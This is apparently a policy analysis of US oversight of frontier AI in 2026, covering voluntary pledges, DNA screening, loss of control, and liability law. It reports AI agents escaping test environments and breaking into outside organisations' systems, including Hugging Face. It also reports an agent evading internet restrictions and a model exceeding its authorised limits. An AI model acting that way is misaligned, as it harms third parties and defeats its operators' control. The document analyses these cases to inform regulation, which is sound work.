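A company can also keep most of its promises and still have an accident they didn't cover. A year after the study, the highest-scoring company's own models broke into Hugging Face. The study had measured disclosure and good practice against the promises of 2023, which barely addressed AI agents escaping from a test.

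### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with the models' abilities. It was a costly promise for a young company, and people who trusted voluntary measures often cited it.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. The news site Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, its rivals carry on and the less careful ones set the pace. In place of the pledge, it offered to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

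The argument is serious. If the most cautious of five racing companies drops out, the world may well be no safer and may have lost its best source of safety research. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and it is most persuasive when the race is closest, which is also when a pause would matter most. A promise with that exception therefore protects the public mainly when the company is comfortably ahead.

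The companies also face financial pressure. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to Reuters figures that Martin cites. A company in that position needs investors to believe that its next model will sell. Martin argues that a company has a business reason to move money and computing power towards safety only when doing so is at least as profitable as making its models more capable, and he sees nothing in the Accord that changes this. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports, while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

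Anthropic's leaders seem to have concluded that all the companies must be bound together. In September Amodei called for slower development of new models until safeguards caught up. He said the most effective way would be to regulate every frontier company in the United States, requiring transparency, outside audits and permanent evaluators inside the companies. Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to accepting such evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to Nautilus. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Two weeks after Musk's post, all three companies signed the Accord, which contains nothing about pacing, as the AI critic Gary Marcus noted.

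### The pauses and the withheld model

The companies' conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence for the other side. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after their models hacked outside organisations, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their internal safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

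OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. At the end of that month it decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

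No statute required any of this, and it must have been expensive. A company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would have released the model. So developers do sometimes stop without a law forcing them to, and officials who trust the companies' judgement can reasonably cite GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

A sceptical official might caution against relying too heavily on these cases, because most of the pauses came after a model had already broken into somebody's systems or escaped its limits. A pause at that stage would be late if the next accident involved a pathogen. The withheld model is stronger evidence, since OpenAI acted on its own tests before release. But in every case the company alone decided how long to wait and what repairs were sufficient. OpenAI had also not always been so cautious. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI's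 executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

It is also hard to know how voluntary the pauses were. By late summer OpenAI faced angry senators, possible lawsuits and talk of new legislation, any of which could have given it a commercial reason to pause. If the threat of regulation helped cause the pauses, they are weak evidence that regulation is unnecessary. The pauses also do not contradict Anthropic's February rewrite, because a few weeks' delay to repair a known fault harms a company much less than an open-ended halt while its rivals continue.

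### What the signatories have done since September

The companies and the administration had little to announce in public for two months. On 3 December members of the government's AI task force met the six signatories (the White House now listed SpaceX in place of Musk's xAI) and set dates for some of the four layers, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
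- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

These dates are an improvement on "should", because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the order of the steps is awkward, because auditors are due to start up to a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards for the controls being assessed. The board committees may then hold their first reviews based on a few weeks' work, just before the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due. Each company's own directors will judge whether it has complied with the Accord.

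## Which measures cover biological weapons and loss of human control?

CAISSI will test a model for biological and chemical dangers if the developer agrees, and the Accord mentions both. But the main federal controls on biological and chemical weapons apply to people, laboratories and DNA suppliers, so they would still apply if an AI developer took no precautions. There is no comparable safeguard against loss of human control. No federal statute or regulation requires a developer to prevent it, and federal agencies have so far offered advice.

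### Weapons bans and select agents

Federal law makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A separate statute bans chemical weapons, and another bans synthesising the smallpox virus without federal authority. None of these laws mentions AI, but they cover a terrorist who gets instructions from a chatbot. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so if someone discovers the plot, police can step in before anyone is hurt.

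The select-agent rules apply earlier, restricting access to the most dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. Any laboratory, public or private, that wants to keep them must register with the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture, meet security requirements and put its staff through FBI background checks. Federal regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict the production of listed chemicals.

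Select-agent rules work best when an attacker has to obtain a germ from somebody who already has it. The health department warned in its guidance for DNA suppliers, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023), that synthesis had "removed the need to directly access the naturally occurring agents". The select-agent rules cover complete genetic material that can produce an infectious select-agent virus, but not every fragment from which a skilled person might assemble it.

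In July 2026, the White House also banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a germ more harmful (Baer, 2026, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*). Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern", according to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). The policy also sets up a group of officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

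### How DNA screening works

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send the sequence to a supplier and receive the physical material within days. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a careful supplier first compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks the customer, then fills, delays or refuses the order. An AI model might tell someone what to order, but somebody still has to make it, so screening is one of the few points where a person can stop a digital design from being turned into biological material.

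Under the 2024 federal framework, suppliers checked each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of genetic code, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). A stretch raised concern if its best match was to a federally regulated agent. This test can miss a new sequence that does the same damage as a known toxin but doesn't closely resemble it, and AI design tools make such sequences easier to produce. On 13 October 2026, the framework was due to switch from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

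### A replacement fifteen months late

Federal advice on screening was voluntary when it began in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal life-sciences funding. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and 180 days to develop a strategy for risky research that receives no federal funding.

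The 90 days ran out in August 2025 without a replacement. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), a Georgia Democrat, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the head of that office, about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA. The White House finally issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms:

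- Recipients of federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. They also have to confirm who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or more.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
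- Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

This improves on the old system, in which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. But the penalties depend on federal funding, so the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A university researcher with a federal grant must use a certified supplier, while a self-funded amateur who wants the same sequence may look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Many suppliers screen all their customers anyway, but no federal rule requires it, and a supplier with only private customers saves money by not screening.

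It is odd to put the strictest checks on grant-holders, the buyers whom the government already knows best. They can still pose a risk. The FBI concluded that a government scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

*US Issues New Rules on Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, lists several other objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT fears that an attacker could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new machines, that the policy applies only in the US, and that there are other ways to alter a germ's DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. NIST also houses CAISI, which is already short of money.

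The worry about short pieces of DNA has become more serious. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new assembly techniques have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless suppliers improve them. This concession is notable because they work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security and has championed screening for years.

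ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, which limits what any American rule can do. But Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may still adopt screening to sell to American buyers. That incentive would be stronger if the screening requirement covered the whole American market.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had three biosecurity items. The November policy largely carries out the first, enforced compulsory screening for federally funded institutions. The second was a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The November policy requires flagged orders to be reported to the FBI, but that doesn't by itself warn one supplier that another has just refused the same person. The third, national-security testing of AI models, fell to CAISI.

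### The screening bills

Congress could extend screening to everyone, and at least two bills aim to make it binding. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 January. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also order a review of gaps in existing federal powers and create a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. Both were still pending on 12 November, when NTI, which wants a law, urged their sponsors to combine them.

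A milder bill, H.R. 3029, would have NIST research better screening methods and convene suppliers, universities and customers to agree on good practice (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). It authorises $5 million a year for five years but does not make screening mandatory. Representative Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who managed the debate, assured members that it would not create "a new regulatory regime". The House passed the bill on 20 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the next day (BillTrack50, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not finished by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current session, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

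Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, suggested in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that the existing statutes behind the select-agent rules could support wider screening. But it called clearer authorisation from Congress "essential", so it evidently didn't want to rely on their current wording in court.

Screening has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking Congress to make screening compulsory. American DNA manufacturers also signed. AI companies can easily support such a law because its duties would fall almost entirely on another industry.

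### How much does AI help?

The case for urgency depends on whether AI helps people who lack laboratory skills. The most direct evidence is a randomized trial, published in February 2026, that gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the work needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without.

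Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent virologists. But with so few successes, it can't rule out a moderate benefit, since two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, whom a model might help past a particular obstacle, and it can't show what novices would achieve with later models.

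The models of 2026 clearly score higher on tests. In April 2026 the non-profit SecureBio (2026) tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of the biological filters switched off, and the model beat every expert human score on SecureBio's fixed-answer biology tests. It also did well on tasks it had to carry out as an agent, though those results were less conclusive. High scores don't necessarily mean that a model helps novices in the laboratory. One OpenAI model had already outscored most expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in April 2025, before the trial found no advantage for novices using models of about that age. Answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than doing the experiment. Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026, so the current gap between test scores and practical help is unknown.

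According to CBS News, Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that might have led to biological weapons. The scientists' intentions and the danger of the research are uncertain. The episode suggests that monitoring can detect suspicious use, though no federal law required Anthropic to monitor for it.

OpenAI says in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it trained the model to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), says layers of such safeguards can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse. He and his co-authors expect a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve an open-weight model or a badly protected closed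 one. If they are right, the attacker will probably choose a model whose developer has done the least to prevent misuse, and controls on DNA and germs will then matter most.

### No federal rule on loss of control

Suppliers can refuse to sell the material needed to make a biological weapon. An AI agent that escapes its operators needs little more than computers and a network connection, and the developer has often supplied both. There is no obvious outside business to regulate, so rules for the developer matter more, but no federal rules for developers are aimed at this danger.

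The June order indirectly covers part of the risk of losing control of a model. Hacking ability helps a model break out of a test environment, so a threshold for that ability may catch some of the models most likely to escape. But the order doesn't require anyone to measure whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down. CAISI's published list of priorities doesn't include loss of control.

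Federal agencies' advice is sensible, but companies can ignore it without penalty. CISA, the NSA and allied governments warned organisations that use AI agents about "behavioral misalignment" and strongly recommended against giving agents unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. The ten practices the agencies published in October go further because they address how developers train and test their own systems. The AI Action Plan also called for federal research on controlling AI systems, which could produce better methods but wouldn't require developers to use them.

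Part of the difficulty is technical. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites its own new set of tests. The claim may be true, but officials have no federal standard to check it against. Even without a perfect measure of alignment, regulators could require developers to log what their agents do, keep a working way to shut those agents down, and report escapes.

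The president's attitude is another obstacle. When asked in September whether he had concerns about AI leading to human extinction, Trump answered, "No, I don't have any," and turned to the danger of losing to China, Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

His administration has since agreed to study the subject. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report is to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability", according to RedState (2026). Jay Clayton said David Sacks would lead the study, CNA reported. Because Sacks opposes compulsory rules, a finding from him that developers can't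 control their models would be more persuasive than a reassuring one.

The task force also put Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, in charge of a committee on reporting and response. The committee is supposed to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Officials could then learn of an AI agent's escape in time to act, if the protocols cover agents that misbehave inside a company's own network and if companies use them. The White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

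| Danger | Binding federal controls | Voluntary federal checks and company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Weapons statutes; select-agent rules; limits on listed chemicals; DNA screening for federally funded buyers | CAISSI's tests; the Accord |
| Large cyberattacks | Criminal law on hacking | Review under the June order; the clearinghouse for software flaws; CAISSI's tests; the Accord |
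| Loss of control | None aimed at it | Federal guidance on AI agents; the Accord's monitoring of alignment; the June order, where escape involves hacking |

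## Can existing law punish or compensate harm caused by AI?

No federal rule makes developers keep control of their models, so officials who oppose new rules rely heavily on laws that apply after something has gone wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to make AI's creators liable for what they build, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing law applies to people who use AI to commit crimes, and it can probably make a developer pay for moderate damage. It works less well when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being asked to, or when a disaster would cost more than the developer is worth.

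### Hacking law and the question of intent

The main federal hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its most general offence, set out in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, is to "intentionally" access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A criminal who uses an AI agent to do this to a hospital's network commits the same offence as one who types the commands himself. Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* explains that the June order's instruction to prosecutors expressly covers "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" and also invokes the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud.

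The accidents of 2026 were different, because nobody at the developers told the agents to enter an outsider's system. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized, according to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Not knowing that the access was illegal is no defense. Just Security notes that in most federal crimes, "knowingly" means only that the defendant was aware of the relevant facts. But a researcher who believes that an agent is running inside a sealed test doesn't know those facts. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't use the Act as it stands to bring a charge over these hacks.

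Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the result is absurd. He told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's accident would produce something like an indictment with a confession attached. He has a point, but the substitution removes the legal difficulty. Courts can attribute employees' intentions to a company when the employees are doing its work. No court has settled whether an AI agent has intentions in the legal sense, or whether its developer is legally responsible for them.

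On 4 August, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose AI-enabled browser can navigate Amazon's website for a customer. The court held that the customer, rather than the AI tool, "accesses" the site, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen reports that the court also held that an AI agent isn't a person under the Act, while noting "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents. Another firm, Shumaker, stresses that the court set no universal rule for attributing an agent's acts to someone.

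The decision will probably help developers whose customers misuse an agent. It may help a developer less when an agent escapes from a test, because the developer is then also the user. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer meant the agent to enter the victim's computer.

Some lawyers think there is a way round this, because part of the Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm alert, argues that a company might fit that description if it switched off a model's safeguards, set it to exploit software flaws and left it a route to the internet. The penalty is up to five years in prison if, for example, the victims lose at least $5,000 or the damage threatens public health.

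The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes reckless damage to a computer only if the access was intentional. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, lists intentional access as the first element a prosecutor must prove. The Act also defines damage as impairing data or a system, so an AI agent that copied a company's secrets and left everything in working order might have caused none.

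The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't fully close this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-copying program spread across university and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. But he had written the program to get into other people's machines, so the access was intentional even if the damage was not. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a lawsuit proceed over a remote software update that had harmed a car's system, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its agents to hack only inside the test.

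Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an accident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. His argument gets stronger with each incident, though a developer can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is inside a particular company's servers. Courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that stopped reading its agents' logs would therefore be taking a legal risk.

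Federal law enforcement doesn't seem eager to test whether existing law can punish harm caused by AI. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, promising to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of such a company.

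Victims can also sue under the Act, but only if somebody has violated it, so the problem of intent applies to these suits too. Congress also ruled out suits under the Act for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software, so someone who claims a developer was careless will need to sue under another law.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, can enforce this ban without proving that a company meant any harm.

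A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Because a likely injury is enough, the FTC could in principle act before anyone is hurt. In a 2015 case against the Wyndham hotel group, a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency can treat poor cybersecurity as unfair. Letting an AI agent run unchecked where it can reach other people's data might qualify for similar reasons. But the injury has to fall on consumers, and the companies would argue that AI's benefits are enormous.

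A company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has brought such cases over broken privacy and security promises for more than twenty years, and the argument for extending them to AI safety is fairly simple. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, a hospital may choose that developer's model partly for that reason. If the developer then skips the tests, the hospital has bought something different from what the developer advertised.

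Whether the FTC can enforce a safety pledge depends on what the company promised. "We test every model" is a statement of fact that investigators can check. The Accord says "We believe each company should" have internal controls, which gives them very little to check. A company can also withdraw a promise openly. Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its pledge to pause training, so it would be hard to call the company deceptive for not pausing in June, though it might owe an explanation to customers who signed up earlier. A developer that has made no promises has none to break. If the FTC enforced safety pledges strictly and Congress required none, lawyers would advise companies to make fewer of them.

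For a first breach, the FTC usually issues an order, often as part of a settlement, that requires the company to stop and may subject it to outside audits for up to twenty years. The company generally pays no fine. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not recover money for consumers by using its main power to seek injunctions. A company that violates an order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 without paying a fine, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking it.

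That sequence makes sense for privacy, where a company that misbehaves once will probably have a chance to do so again. It offers much less protection if the first breach could be the catastrophe. An order could still be useful after a smaller accident, since it would in effect be a binding rule for one developer, but the FTC would need to word it precisely. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have "reasonable" data security, because the requirement was too vague to enforce. An order to keep AI agents under "reasonable" control could fail for the same reason, and evaluators don't yet agree on what a more specific order should contain.

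### The FTC investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official called the investigation industry-wide. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that it also covers METR, the non-profit that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse safety incidents. The legal basis is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

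Two weeks later the agency sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena was about 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also mentions the request for marketing materials. That request suggests that investigators may be comparing what the companies told customers with what they did.

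On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them.

When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Infobae reported that, as of early November, the agency had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony.

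FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, Infobae reports. That view would make it harder for a company to claim that it didn't expect what its system did. It would not settle the matter, because telling a system to pass a hacking test isn't obviously telling it to attack a third party.

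Whatever the outcome of the case, the subpoenas give the government a legal power to demand a developer's internal records, which the June order and CAISSI's agreements do not. The investigation may also influence the companies before it reaches any finding. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. But Anthropic has also warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to support that warning. If companies believe that the FTC chooses its targets for political reasons, they may decide to mend relations with the White House rather than improve their safety measures.

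### Negligence and defective products

People harmed by AI can sue for damages under state law without having to prove that anyone intended the harm. In a negligence case, they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss.

American courts usually find a duty of care when someone's activity creates a risk of physical harm. They are more reluctant when the only loss is financial. If a runaway AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, the network's owner might recover its losses while thousands of shops that couldn't take cards recovered nothing.

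Reasonable care depends largely on what the developer could have foreseen. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed in The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, says negligence could be hard to establish if a model behaves in a harmful way not seen before, and warns of "victims without perpetrators". Other experts in the same article think a developer could well be liable if its agent hacks a company during the developer's own tests, especially if staff had warned about security beforehand. Developers' own publications may also be evidence against them. A company that has published a framework on the danger of its models helping to make biological weapons can hardly claim later that this harm was unforeseeable.

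Causation would be harder to prove in a biological attack than in a hack. The victims would have to show that the terrorist relied on the model and couldn't have managed just as well with textbooks. The developer would also argue that the terrorist's crime relieved it of responsibility, which courts often accept unless the crime was foreseeable. A recent California law prevents developers and users from escaping liability by blaming the AI itself, according to HuffPost Greece's *Όταν η ΑΙ «κάνει τα δικά της», ποιος αναλαμβάνει την ευθύνη*, a summary of a Reuters explainer. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the blame.

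Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A product may be defective because the maker built one unit wrongly, the whole design is unsafe or the warnings are inadequate. For an unsafe design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. For AI, the alternative might be the same model with its biological filters switched on, or with a monitor that shuts it down when it leaves its test environment. A claim might therefore succeed even though nobody knows how to train a model that never misbehaves.

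Lawyers disagree about whether software is a product. Some want to keep the traditional definition, which covers tangible goods, and say that software is closer to a service or to published information. Courts have long hesitated to hold publishers strictly liable for bad advice in a book. Others argue that software should count as a product because a company sells the same program to millions of people who can't inspect it, as a carmaker does with brakes, and the maker is best placed to find the fault. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. That was an early ruling by a trial court, so other courts can disagree.

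Even if every court treated AI as a product, product liability would not cover all harm caused by AI, because it applies only to companies that sell or distribute something. Some of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a victim of such a model might have to sue for negligence instead.

In the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to someone who keeps a tiger and fails to lock the cage. Under existing law, a person who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes even if they locked the cage properly, and courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives. Plaintiffs could ask judges to extend that rule to frontier AI, so that they wouldn't have to prove a developer failed to take reasonable care, but judges have traditionally applied it to few activities.

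It is also unclear who should pay when one company builds an agent and another uses it. Amin Vahdat, a Google executive quoted in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026), likened the question to whether computer makers should be liable when people use their machines to do harm. The comparison works reasonably well when a customer orders a cyberattack, but badly when an agent ignores its customer's instructions, which a laptop doesn't do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Two proposals in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would assign more of that responsibility to developers.

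Finally, someone has to sue. Hugging Face was the victim in the best-documented case so far, but HuffPost Greece reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he does not plan to sue. A California non-profit instead sued OpenAI over the hack under the state's unfair competition law.

### Can the threat of damages prevent a catastrophe?

Liability can change behaviour before an accident if companies expect to pay for one. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, makes this case in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that investors won't fund products that carry high liability, and that lawsuits made cars safer and led drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She also supports new safety laws, but as additions to the existing system.

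Cars and drugs injure people often enough for lawyers, insurers and manufacturers to learn from each case, but an AI catastrophe may come without earlier cases of the same kind. Delay is a related problem. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent certification of AI, said in *AI on Trial* (Hansen) that a developer might face a negligence suit ten years after building a model, when a jury would have to work out what the developer should have foreseen. The delay is real, though Freedman has an interest in stressing it because he wants certified companies to have an advantage in court.

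The economist Steven Shavell gave a general account of when lawsuits work better than rules in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He identified four considerations:

| Consideration | Which it favours | How it applies to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of reducing them | Liability | Largely true, though developers can't always predict their own models |
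| A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does | Regulation | True of the worst cases |
| A company may escape a lawsuit | Regulation | Victims may not notice an intrusion or be able to trace a pathogen to a model |
| Courts spend money mainly after harm occurs, while regulators must supervise everyone | Liability | True, but there are few frontier developers to supervise |

The third consideration has already arisen in practice. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed until Anthropic found the intrusions in its own records, according to Cohen and colleagues. Shavell concluded that a society would often do best to use both liability and rules. Frontier AI looks like a good candidate for this combination, with liability for the many accidents a company can pay for and rules for the few it can't.

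Legal liability can give a company too little reason to prevent harm that it could not fully pay for. Suppose a developer's work has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, which makes the expected harm $1 billion a year. If the company can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected bill is $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. If extra precautions costing $400 million a year would remove the danger, society would gain a net $600 million a year from them. But a company that considered only its liability would lose a net $300 million a year by taking them.

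Managers of real companies have other reasons to avoid a disaster. They don't want to kill anybody, and they would lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though no court had ordered it to. But the calculation may also overstate what liability can achieve. Anthropic's hoped-for valuation of more than $2 trillion reflects profits that investors expect, and much of that value would disappear after a disaster, when victims needed it. Teachout's theory predicts that a warning of existential risk would drive investors away, but Anthropic gave them one and still pitched one of the largest share sales in history. This may be partly because shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

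One reply is to make developers buy insurance. If the company in the example had to carry $50 billion of insurance, victims could collect $150 billion rather than $100 billion. The insurer would also want to inspect the company and charge more for dangerous practices. Unlike the Accord's auditors, it would lose its own money if it missed something. But insurers can't cover a trillion dollars either, and they have no history of AI catastrophes to base a price on. Nuclear power faces a similar problem. Federal law requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion for an accident, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that level.

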